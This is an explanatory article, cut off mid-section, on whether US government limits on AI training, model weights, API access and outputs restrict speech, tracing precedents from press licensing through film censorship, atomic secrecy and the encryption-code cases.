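# Government restriction of AI development and free speech

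## What is being restricted, and what counts as restricting speech

Governments have begun to restrict how companies build, share and sell access to artificial intelligence, and some opponents call these restrictions censorship. The dispute is partly about law and partly about what sort of thing an AI model is. A limit on making turbines is ordinary industrial regulation, but a similar limit on printing presses would immediately raise a problem under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids government to abridge freedom of speech or of the press. Language models have something in common with both turbines and printing presses, and lawyers disagree about which comparison should govern.

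On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In November, four nonprofit groups sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing advanced systems at all (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). The groups allege that the companies cannot keep their models from causing catastrophic harm and are violating California law (Broadband Breakfast, *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models*, 2026).

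In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, the lawyer Preston Byrne (2026) described what some safety advocates want as "draconian government control over speech and publication". His target was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants a worldwide halt to work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Byrne also wrote that there is no evidence for the catastrophe Yudkowsky fears, or that state control would be the remedy. The charge of censorship needs a separate argument from this one about risk, because it assumes that building or offering a model is speech or publication.

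### How a language model is made, and where a rule can apply

A language model is a program that continues text. To build one, a developer collects a very large body of writing and computer code and splits it into short pieces called tokens. A network of simple arithmetic operations takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers inside the network start out random, so its first predictions are useless. Training software compares each prediction with the token that followed, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, the network predicts well enough to carry on a conversation or write a working program.

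Developers then train the model further by rewarding some answers over others, which largely determines what it refuses and how it talks. The final numbers are the model weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the weights and the architecture, the plan of how the operations fit together, make up the entire functioning model. Running the model on a request produces output, which may be text, an image, code, or an action such as buying a ticket.

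A government can step in at any of these points, the earliest of which is computing power. A computing cap forbids any training run above a set number of arithmetic operations, and an inspector could enforce it by checking chips and their use without reading the data or the output. A training licence forbids the run until an official approves it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, defend a similar scheme called "approval regulation". They borrow from the rules for aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors (a reactor's builder needs permission to construct it and a licence to operate it), and would require approval for training, for releasing weights and for giving customers access. They also consider classifying AI research, which would forbid scientists to publish certain findings.

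Some developers publish their models' weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) explains that anyone can then download the weights, modify them and run them. An analysis of Meta's Llama 3.2 model in Lawfare pointed out that, without the training data, users can adjust the weights but cannot retrain the model to generate new ones. A ban on sharing weights would end this kind of publication and leave users with only what the developer offers through its own servers.

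The leading American laboratories have usually used that second arrangement, keeping the weights private and selling access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send a request and get an answer back. An access restriction limits who may use the API. The June order was a restriction of this kind, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order's use of export law unprecedented because it reached people who merely used a model.

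An output rule governs what the finished model may or must produce. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a government worried about safety requires companies to block detailed instructions for building weapons, conspiracy theories, and encouragement of self-harm. In the second, a government worried about liberal bias orders chatbots to present diverse political viewpoints. A rule could also apply to the documents in which a company writes down the values it wants its model to have. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating the contents of those documents raises First Amendment problems. A disclosure duty makes a developer publish something, such as safety test results or a summary of its training data. It does not stop any model, but the First Amendment also limits compelled speech, which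 is expression that the government requires.

### The information-tool argument

The general case against such rules treats AI as a tool for handling information. Put as premises, it runs:

1. People use AI to learn, think and write.
2. Freedom of speech protects the tools of expression, and it protects listeners as well as speakers.
3. So a rule that limits the tool limits speech.
4. Once the public accepts such a power for AI, government will reuse it to control information more widely.

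The claim about how people use AI is empirical. The claim about tools and listeners is legal, and so is the inference that limiting the tool limits speech. The claim about reuse is a prediction. A person can accept any one of these while rejecting the others.

The empirical claim is well supported for chatbots. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and most of them are very likely reading, asking or drafting. The claim fits less well when a model carries out tasks as an agent. At a NetCaucus (2026) panel on Capitol Hill in September, Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked, without offering an answer, what the First Amendment has to do with an agent that buys the wrong airline tickets. The same model may explain a statute to one customer and repair software for another, so a single restriction can affect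 both kinds of use.

Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, an internet trade association, made the legal claim most plainly at the same panel. He said that neither a video camera nor a language model is a person, but both are tools of speech. He argued that living Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no constitutional rights, and that a state would violate the First Amendment by taxing newspapers' ink and paper even if it left them free to print what they liked. He discussed the AI companies only after readers and tools, though he also regards the companies' choices of data, tone and humour as expressive. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) adds the practical argument that if output is not speech, government may decide what answers a model is allowed to give.

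The law recognizes a right to receive information, but that right is weaker than the Aristotle example suggests. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court acknowledged that refusing a visa to a Belgian Marxist affected the First Amendment rights of the Americans who wanted to hear him speak, but it upheld the refusal. Brown notes that some philosophers read a citizen's right to information as a reason for government to do more, for instance by requiring media to present opposing views fairly. On that reading, the listener's interest could support some output rules.

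The step from restricting a tool to restricting speech needs the most support. A special tax on ink and paper singles out the press. But newspapers also pay ordinary property tax and obey the fire code. Both make printing more expensive, yet hardly anyone thinks the fire code abridges freedom of the press. So burdening a tool of expression is not enough by itself to count as restricting speech. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center made a similar point about AI on the panel, saying that some of what developers do in creating a chatbot is expressive, a lot of it is not, and the difficulty is telling which is which.

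Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and that this puts protected expression at risk. If so, legislators have reason to draft narrowly or refuse the power. But the prediction that later administrations will reuse the power does little to show that a particular computing cap is unconstitutional, because a judge decides on the rule in the case. A ruling upholding the cap would not show that the prediction is wrong either.

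### The legal steps

The First Amendment applies only to government action. If a chatbot refuses to write an insult or discuss a drug recipe because its maker chose to restrict it, the user may have a fair complaint about the product but has no First Amendment claim. The maker may have a First Amendment claim of its own. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as expressive, and Brown reasons that a developer's decision to keep its chatbot from saying certain things arguably is too. The First Amendment does apply if an official threatened the company into the refusal, because the government is then censoring through the company. Court orders also count as government action, even when private groups ask for them, so the companies in the November lawsuit can raise the First Amendment in their defence.

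The next question is coverage, or whether the activity counts as speech at all. Hanging a curtain in a window does not, but the Supreme Court held in *Spence v. Washington* (1974) that hanging a flag upside down with a peace symbol taped to it did, because the student meant to convey a message and onlookers would probably understand it. Courts apply this test to conduct and seldom need it for written or spoken words. For AI, the answer may differ between stages of production. Barthold argues that output is speech and not conduct. Weights are harder to classify. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they function mainly as instructions to a machine, unlike the source code in which programmers express ideas to each other. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment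 limits how far government can restrict the publication and use of open models.

If the activity is not covered, the government needs only a reasonable link between its rule and some legitimate purpose, and it nearly always wins. If the activity is covered, courts must still decide whether it is protected, which depends on whether the government's reasons justify the restriction. The government wins fairly often in these cases too.

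A court then asks whether the rule is content-based, meaning that it applies because of what is said. A town's rule limiting all lawn signs to one square metre is content-neutral, while a rule that allows signs for house sales but forbids signs for candidates is content-based. Brown's two imagined governments, one concerned with safety and the other with bias, would both be making content-based rules, because an official has to look at what the chatbot said to know whether the company complied. A computing cap looks content-neutral by comparison.

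As a result, a cap that prevents a model from existing may face an easier test than a rule that stops a finished model from answering one question. But a government can't always get the easier test by describing a restriction as a rule about conduct. It tried this in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), when it defended a ban on material support for terrorist groups. The plaintiffs wanted to teach such groups how to use international law peacefully. Because their conduct consisted of communicating a message, the Supreme Court applied a more demanding test than it uses for conduct, though it still upheld the law. A court might do the same if a government restricted a model because its answers teach people dangerous things.

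A prior restraint stops expression before it happens, while an ordinary penalty follows it. For example, a town imposes a prior restraint if it requires a clerk to approve each leaflet before people hand it out, but not if it fines them for littering afterwards. American courts have long been suspicious of prior restraints. The term applies only to activity that counts as speech, so requiring a permit to build a garage is not a prior restraint. Mark and Scher think a licence to release a model would probably survive as an administrative prior restraint, given proper procedures. They expect much more trouble for classified research, where the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that because nobody knows whether weights are speech, any licensing scheme for them should include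 First Amendment protections from the start.

All this determines the level of scrutiny, or how good the government's reasons must be. Content-based rules normally face strict scrutiny, which requires a rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. An ordinance against posters criticising the school board would fail this test. The Supreme Court applied it in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, Calvert (2026) regards that decision as a strong protection for new communications technologies generally. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to advance a substantial or important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A ban on loudspeakers in residential streets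 after ten at night would usually pass.

### The O'Brien test

Courts apply a separate version of intermediate scrutiny to rules on conduct that happen to burden expression. For example, a city might ban open fires in its parks during a drought, which would also stop protesters from burning an effigy of the mayor there. The test comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War, and federal law made destroying the card a crime. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and set four conditions that rules of this kind must meet.

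1. The rule must be within the government's constitutional power. Cities may make fire regulations.
2. It must further an important or substantial interest. Preventing wildfires is one.
3. That interest must have nothing to do with suppressing expression. The fire ban qualifies; a ban on burning effigies of the mayor would not.
4. The burden on expression must be no greater than is essential to the interest. A ban on flames passes, since the protesters can still march and shout. A ban on all gatherings in the park, in case somebody lights a match, goes too far.

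If training a model is expressive enough for the test to apply, a computing cap would probably meet the first condition, because Congress has power over interstate commerce. Byrne's complaint about evidence would matter legally under the requirement of an important interest. Preventing mass-casualty attacks is plainly important, but in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) the Court's lead opinion required the government to show that the harms are real rather than conjectural and that the rule would reduce them. That is hard to show with forecasts about systems that do not exist yet.

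The third condition depends on the government's motive. A cap meant to prevent automated cyberattacks has a purpose unrelated to expression, but a cap meant to keep persuasive political chatbots out of an election is aimed at expression and would face strict scrutiny instead.

Later cases have softened the word "essential" in the last condition. The government need not choose the least restrictive rule, but it must show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail. An opponent of the cap would argue that safeguards on particular outputs, or screening customers who ask for dangerous capabilities, would be enough. The government would answer that users can get around safeguards and that nobody can recall weights once they are public.

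## Controls on presses, film and atomic research, 1643 to 1986

American judges trace their distrust of prior restraint to the licensing of books in seventeenth-century England. In June 1643 Parliament, then at war with Charles I, ordered that nobody print a book or pamphlet until a licenser had approved it and the printer had entered it in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. The guild's officers could search for and seize unlicensed presses. After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 set up a similar system. It aimed to cut the number of master printers to twenty and required anyone setting up a press to notify the guild. England therefore controlled presses as well as texts, much as some people now propose to track advanced chips and license the models that developers train on them.

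John Milton attacked the 1643 order the following year in *Areopagitica*, an unlicensed pamphlet. He argued that people learn to judge well by meeting error as well as truth, so removing bad books doesn't make readers good. He also thought that licensing would fail at its own purpose, because bad ideas also spread through conversation and song, which a consistent censor would have to license too. Licensing needed learned men, who he thought would find the work too tedious to keep doing. He also complained that an author who thought of an improvement while the book was at the printer's would have to return to the licenser for permission. Milton objected to examining books before publication, but he accepted that the authorities could destroy a harmful book afterwards, and he would not have tolerated Catholic writings.

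Parliament ignored him, and licensing continued, with gaps, for another fifty years. It ended in 1695 because the House of Commons declined to renew the Act. The Commons objected mostly on practical grounds: the guild had a monopoly, its officers searched people's houses, and imported books sat at the docks waiting for inspection. Governments still prosecuted printers for what they published, and from 1712 they also taxed newspapers.

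### Injunctions against newspapers

The lapse of licensing left a rule that the jurist William Blackstone later stated. He wrote that liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications", and that a printer who publishes something illegal must take the consequences. The Supreme Court quoted him in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), its first major case on prior restraint.

A 1925 Minnesota law let a judge shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Jay Near published *The Saturday Press*, which alleged that a Jewish gangster controlled gambling and bootlegging in Minneapolis and that the chief of police was taking part in the corruption. After nine issues, the county attorney obtained an order that stopped the paper, without having to prove any of the articles false. To defend himself, Near would have had to prove both that the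 articles were true and that he had published them with good motives.

Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote for the majority that this was "of the essence of censorship". If Near started another paper about official misconduct, he would risk jail unless a judge approved of its character, so the judge was acting as a licenser. Minnesota had argued that it was regulating a business, not publication. Hughes answered that a man with a right to publish one issue does not lose it by publishing nine. Officials who thought Near had lied about them could sue him for libel after publication.

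Hughes allowed some exceptions. A government could stop the publication of troopship sailing dates in wartime, and it could act against obscenity and incitement to violence. The court struck down Minnesota's law by five votes to four. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Near v. Minnesota*, the state's lower house had already voted to repeal the law, but the state senate blocked the bill.

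*Near* matters for AI because it applies to courts as well as licensing boards. An injunction like the one the nonprofit groups requested in November 2026 would stop future work, as the order against Near did. The companies would still have to show that developing a model is speech, whereas nobody doubted that publishing a newspaper was.

### Film boards

Ohio required distributors to get a censor's approval before showing a film, and the Supreme Court upheld the requirement in *Mutual Film v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). The Court reasoned that showing films was "a business, pure and simple", and that films were not part of the press. It also worried that film's appeal could make it unusually harmful. In today's terms, the Court decided that free speech guarantees did not cover film, so states could censor it freely.

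The Court reversed itself 37 years later, in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952). New York had withdrawn the licence for Roberto Rossellini's film *The Miracle* because officials found it sacrilegious. The justices said that selling films for profit did not take them outside the First Amendment, since publishers also sell books and newspapers for profit. Any special capacity for harm might affect how far a state could control films, but it did not remove their protection either. By the same reasoning, AI is not excluded from the First Amendment just because companies sell it or because it may be dangerous. However, the decision does not show that model weights are like a film, which an audience watches.

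*Burstyn* left the film boards in place. Ronald Freedman, who owned a theatre in Baltimore, challenged Maryland's board by showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state admitted that the film was unobjectionable and would have received a licence, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction. It did not forbid states to require films in advance. It held that a state doing so must provide three safeguards:

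1. The censor has to prove that the film is unprotected. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it is protected.
2. The censor must either issue the licence or go to court within a short, fixed time. Only a judge can impose a final ban, and any restraint before the judge decides must merely keep things as they are, for as short a time as possible.
3. The procedure must guarantee a prompt final decision by a court.

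Maryland provided none of these. If the board rejected a film, the exhibitor had to sue and could not show the film in the meantime. One distributor had waited four months for a first ruling and six for final success on appeal. The justices thought delay mattered because a theatre owner has little reason to fight for months over one film. They also suspected that people employed to censor will do it too readily, and noted that Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case. Three years later the Supreme Court found Chicago's process too slow because it took 50 to 57 days before anyone went to a judge.

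These safeguards would complicate some proposals to license AI. Mark and Scher, for example, want companies to demonstrate safety before they get permission. If *Freedman* applied, the government would instead have to prove quickly that the model was unprotected or dangerous. A judge can watch a film in an afternoon, but a serious test of a frontier model may take weeks and depend on information that only the developer has. The government's best answer is probably *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Court held that a content-neutral permit system for a public park did not need the *Freedman* safeguards. That ruling would help an agency that tested whether a model could break into computer networks, but it would help much less if the agency also examined the model's opinions.

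Court rulings weakened film censorship, and legislatures ended it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Freedman v. Maryland*, only four states and a few cities still censored films by 1962. Maryland rewrote its censorship procedure after losing the case and kept its board until the legislature let it expire in 1981.

### Mail from abroad

Unlike the earlier cases, *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, which the Supreme Court also decided in 1965, concerned someone who wanted to receive a publication rather than publish or exhibit something. A 1962 federal law required the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from certain foreign countries if officials judged it to be "communist political propaganda". The Post Office then sent the addressee a card and destroyed the item if the card was not returned within 20 days. Corliss Lamont, who published pamphlets, sued after officials held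 back his copy of the *Peking Review*.

The government said that returning a card was a small inconvenience, but the justices struck the law down because having to return it could deter people from requesting the mail. A schoolteacher without tenure, for example, might hesitate to ask in writing for something that federal officials had labelled as propaganda. The First Amendment Encyclopedia calls the decision the first in which the Court struck down a federal law under the speech and press clauses.

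Justice William Brennan's concurring opinion is the part of the case that now matters most to the information-tool argument. He recognized that the senders' rights might be hard to defend because a foreign government had produced the material, so he relied on the addressees' own right to receive it. Without that right, he wrote, there would be "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers". Barthold makes the same kind of argument about reading Aristotle.

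*Lamont* would be a strong precedent against a law that made customers register with the government before using a chatbot that officials considered propagandist. It would be much weaker against a law prompted by concerns unrelated to ideas, because the postal law singled out mail for its political content and the government did not claim a large public interest in holding it. A court would have a harder case if officials restricted a model because it could write working cyberattacks.

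### Atomic secrecy

The most direct precedent for classifying AI research is the secrecy around nuclear physics, which physicists began themselves. In 1940 Leo Szilard and others withheld papers that might have helped Germany build a bomb. One paper reported measurements showing that carbon would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher cite this history in support of classifying some AI research.

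Congress made the secrecy compulsory in 1946, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept it. The Act covers "restricted data", which means all data the government has not declassified about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing the special nuclear material that goes into them, or using that material to generate energy. Restricted data is secret from the moment someone creates it, whereas a document normally becomes secret when an official decides that it should be. A physicist who worked out a bomb design alone, without having seen a government document, would have created restricted data by writing it down.

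The government tested this power against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland had written an article for it called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The magazine's lawyers said he had only gathered facts any diligent person could find. The government disputed this and argued that public facts can become secret when somebody puts them together.

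In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to hold until a trial. In his opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), he objected only to the technical portions of the article, not to the magazine's attack on nuclear secrecy. The physicist Hans Bethe said in an affidavit that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the manuscript, and Warren concluded that some of its concepts were new to the public and vital to the weapon.

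Warren thought the article could save a medium-sized country some time in building a hydrogen bomb by steering it away from mistakes. He did not think a reader could build one in a basement, because that would take a large industry and many skilled people. In his view, the time saved was enough to bring the article within *Near*'s exception for troop movements. The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren replied that those papers described events at least three years old and that no statute like the Atomic Energy Act had been involved.

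He then compared the two mistakes he could make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe press freedom, but later judges could put that right. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this a disparity of risk. Advocates of restricting AI research could make the same argument about a method for building an uncontrollable system.

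The argument can justify almost any restraint. Nearly every infringement of free speech looks small next to the end of the world, so a judge who compares only the size of the harms will almost always favor censorship. The probability of the harm has to matter too. Warren also had a particular text, a statute, and sworn statements from weapons experts to consider. But the test he borrowed from two justices in the Pentagon Papers case required an immediate harm, and it is hard to call helping some unnamed country finish a bomb sooner immediate. A government trying to classify a paper about AI training would have an even weaker case if it couldn't say what the paper would enable a reader to build.

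Warren expected the case to reach the Supreme Court. Instead, the secret got out while the appeal was pending. In September 1979 the *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government gave up its effort to stop Morland's article a day later, as Babcock and O'Toole (1979), in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, reported in the *Washington Post*. The magazine published it that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.*

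The appeals court therefore never ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional. Warren's opinion is a trial judge's ruling from early in the case and does not bind other judges. The rules on restricted data are the only control described here that is still in force. It is still unsettled whether the government may use them to silence someone who has worked out a secret independently.

### A tax on ink and a closed bookshop

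Licences and injunctions stop particular works, but a government can also burden everyone who uses a press by making supplies expensive or closing the building. Two Supreme Court decisions from the 1980s show when it may do so.

Minnesota exempted newspapers from its sales tax, but in 1971 it began to tax the paper and ink they used. In 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 worth each publication used in a year. As a result, only 11 publishers paid the tax that year, and the Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid $608,634 of the $893,355 total.

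In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the tax. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor found no sign that the legislature wanted to punish newspapers, but said the company did not need to prove such a motive. She reasoned that a state cannot ruin newspapers with a general sales tax without also ruining other businesses, whose owners vote. That political check is much weaker when a tax falls on newspapers alone, and editors may soften their criticism for fear of a higher rate. Minnesota argued that its newspapers paid less than they would have under the sales tax. O'Connor rejected this defense, partly because a state that can tax the press separately can raise the burden later. She also held that targeting a few large publishers was unconstitutional in itself.

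In *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled against a shop in Kenmore, New York, that sold sexually explicit books. A deputy sheriff had watched customers have sex and offer it for money on the premises, with the management's knowledge. Under a state health law, officials could close a building for a year if it was used for prostitution. New York's highest court had refused to allow the closure, applying the O'Brien test and reasoning that a court could forbid the sex without closing the shop.

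The Supreme Court reversed that decision and said that the O'Brien test did not apply, because the customers' conduct, unlike David O'Brien's burning of his draft card, expressed nothing. The closure would make it harder to sell books, but a prison sentence also makes it harder for a thief to give speeches, and no court tests theft laws under the First Amendment for that reason. The justices said that they apply First Amendment scrutiny to a penalty of this kind only if the conduct that triggered it had a significant expressive element or the law inevitably singles out people engaged in expression, as the ink tax did. They added that the shop might have had a claim if it had shown that the prosecutor had sought the closure because of the books.

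When the case returned to New York, the state's highest court again refused to close the shop, this time under the state constitution, and the shop stayed open. The court wrote in *People ex rel. Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc.* (1986) that what counts is "not who is aimed at but who is hit". A developer could use that ruling against a New York law on AI, but not against a federal one.

### What this implies for computing power

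If Congress taxed all the electricity used by data centres, AI companies would pay along with banks and weather forecasters, and *Minneapolis Star* would not help them. If it instead taxed only chips used to train language models, and exempted each company's first $100 million of spending, a handful of developers would pay nearly all of the tax. If a court accepted that those developers were engaged in expression, as newspapers are, the tax would closely resemble Minnesota's, and a need for revenue would not justify it.

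A computing cap is harder to classify. The government would rely on *Arcara*, because the cap would apply equally to a model that predicts protein shapes. If a court agreed, the cap would not even have to pass the O'Brien test described in section 1. Opponents would reply that the companies near the limit are mostly training general-purpose models that write and answer questions, so the cap inevitably singles out those companies.

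A cap would be easier to defend against this objection if the government could show that danger rises with the size of the training run. O'Connor allowed different treatment when some special characteristic of the press justified it, and in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) the Court accepted special rules for cable companies because each controlled what reached its subscribers' televisions. Without evidence of rising danger, the threshold would start to look like Minnesota's $100,000 exemption, an arbitrary cutoff that burdened only a few large companies.

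*Arcara* also helps the government less than it first appears. The justices stressed that the owners could sell the same books at another address. Under a national cap, a developer could not train a model above the limit anywhere in the United States, although it could still build smaller ones.

Officials' own statements could also lead a court to strike down a law that might otherwise have survived. In the 1930s Louisiana taxed the advertising revenue of its larger newspapers, most of which opposed Senator Huey Long. Long and the governor sent legislators a circular that called it "a tax on lying". The Supreme Court struck down the tax in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), and O'Connor later thought the apparent wish to punish those newspapers may have been part of the reason. Opponents of a computing cap would search its sponsors' statements for a similar motive.

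## Encryption code, data and search results as speech, 1991 to 2022

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon spread over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for almost three years on suspicion of exporting munitions without a licence, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

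Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department put encryption software on the US Munitions List, alongside tanks and body armour, because good encryption would make it harder for the National Security Agency to read messages it intercepted abroad. The government said it had no objection to ideas about encryption. According to the U.S. Departments of State and Commerce's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, a brief in one of the lawsuits over these rules, President Clinton determined in 1996 that the software needed control because it could encrypt data, not because of "any possible informational value". Someone who wants to restrict an AI model because it can break into computer networks is giving the same kind of reason.

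A researcher who wanted to publish encryption code had to ask whether the list covered it and, if so, apply for a licence. In late 1996 Clinton moved most of this licensing to the Commerce Department, whose officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could appeal within the department but not to a court. Posting code on the internet counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions against downloads from abroad, so a mathematician in Chicago could need a federal licence to put her work on her own web page. The department did not exempt encryption software once it was public, as it did most other software, but it did exempt printed books.

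### The same code in a book and on a disk

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C that other programmers can read. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included printed source code. The department said he did not need its permission. A week later, Karn asked about a diskette containing the same source code, and the department classified it as a "defense article".

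Karn sued and lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Charles Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the source code together with its explanatory comments. He remarked that source code by itself was merely a means of commanding a computer. Object code was not at issue. Because the government objected to what the disk could help a computer do, Richey found the rule content-neutral and applied the O'Brien test.

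Karn argued that the restriction accomplished nothing, since foreigners could get the same code from the book or the internet. Richey refused to weigh this argument, calling it a disagreement with the President's foreign policy that judges should not review. He applied the O'Brien test very leniently, given that two years earlier the lead opinion in *Turner Broadcasting* had called for evidence of real harm. A developer fighting an export limit on an AI model would cite *Turner* to counter the government's reliance on *Karn*.

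Karn also called the disk a "tool of speech" and cited the Supreme Court's decision on Minnesota's ink tax. Richey answered in a three-sentence footnote that Minnesota had singled out publications for special taxation and that nothing similar had happened to Karn. The footnote is an early judicial answer to the information-tool argument, but a weak precedent. When Karn appealed, the D.C. Circuit sent the case back in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) without deciding the constitutional questions, because the Commerce Department had since taken over the rules.

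The distinction between the book and the disk made some practical sense. Karn admitted that using the printed code took more time and effort, since somebody had to type or scan it first. But in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of exported books to rebuild a new version of PGP. Readers abroad could therefore get the ideas and, with some patience, the program. A similar exemption would be useless for model weights. A model with a trillion weights, printed at a thousand to the page, would fill a billion pages, and nobody could learn much by reading them.

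### Source code as scientific writing

Daniel Bernstein had a stronger case on the facts than Karn. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper and in source code that filled less than four printed pages. He later added instructions in English. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three, and gave up its claim to the paper only after he sued. Bernstein meant Snuffle partly as a political argument. The rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can reverse, and he wanted to show how easily anyone could turn a hash function into an encryption program. His code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own.

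Bernstein won in the trial court and again in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as economists use graphs. One of Bernstein's experts, Harold Abelson of MIT, had illustrated this with square roots. The definition of the square root of 2 doesn't include a way to calculate it. One ancient method is to guess 1, divide 2 by the guess, and average the two numbers to get 1.5, then repeat with 1.5 to get about 1.417, and so on. Source code states a procedure like this exactly, and colleagues can run it to check that it works.

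The government replied that code differs from a recipe because it can control a computer without conveying any information to the user. Fletcher pointed out that the Supreme Court had not considered whether David O'Brien's burning draft card kept him warm, and she rejected the idea that "even one drop" of functionality could cancel the protection that expression would otherwise have.

Fletcher found source code expressive and so treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint. She held it unconstitutional because it gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked the safeguards that the Supreme Court had required of film censors in *Freedman*. It set no firm deadline for decisions, and rejected applicants could not go to court. She did not decide whether the rules were content-based, so she never chose between strict and intermediate scrutiny, and she expressed no view on object code.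 She also suggested, without deciding, that limits on encryption might infringe the rights of everyone who needed it for privacy. Supporters of the information-tool argument similarly appeal to the rights of people who use AI.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein used code to communicate, but he thought exporting encryption code was normally conduct, because most people wanted to use it and very few could read it. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to his own work, without striking them down for everybody. His reasoning would apply more strongly to an AI model, which far more people use than study.

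Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that its rules covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a licence for the same book in electronic form. A trial judge ruled against him, reasoning that encryption code is inherently functional.

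The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges decided only that the First Amendment covers source code, not whether the export rules were constitutional. They thought a program's function should matter later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for a restriction, and they repeated the requirement from *Turner* that the government prove real harm. They discussed intermediate scrutiny without applying it, and they did not rule on object code. The government had amended its rules after the oral argument, so the judges sent the case back to the lower court to consider the amended rules.

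Those January 2000 amendments let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they notified the Commerce Department. Software companies had complained for years that they were losing foreign customers because of the old rules. Meanwhile, the Ninth Circuit had agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel and had withdrawn Fletcher's opinion, which is behind the popular slogan "code is speech" but has no legal force. Rozenshtein recounts that the dispute ended before the larger panel could rule, with Bernstein free to post his code. The government relaxed the encryption rules itself, and no court ever struck them down in a final judgment.

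### A program for unlocking DVDs

Film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could play them. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online worked out how a licensed player decrypted the discs. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program that did the same. He was apparently trying to build a DVD player for the Linux operating system, which had no licensed one.

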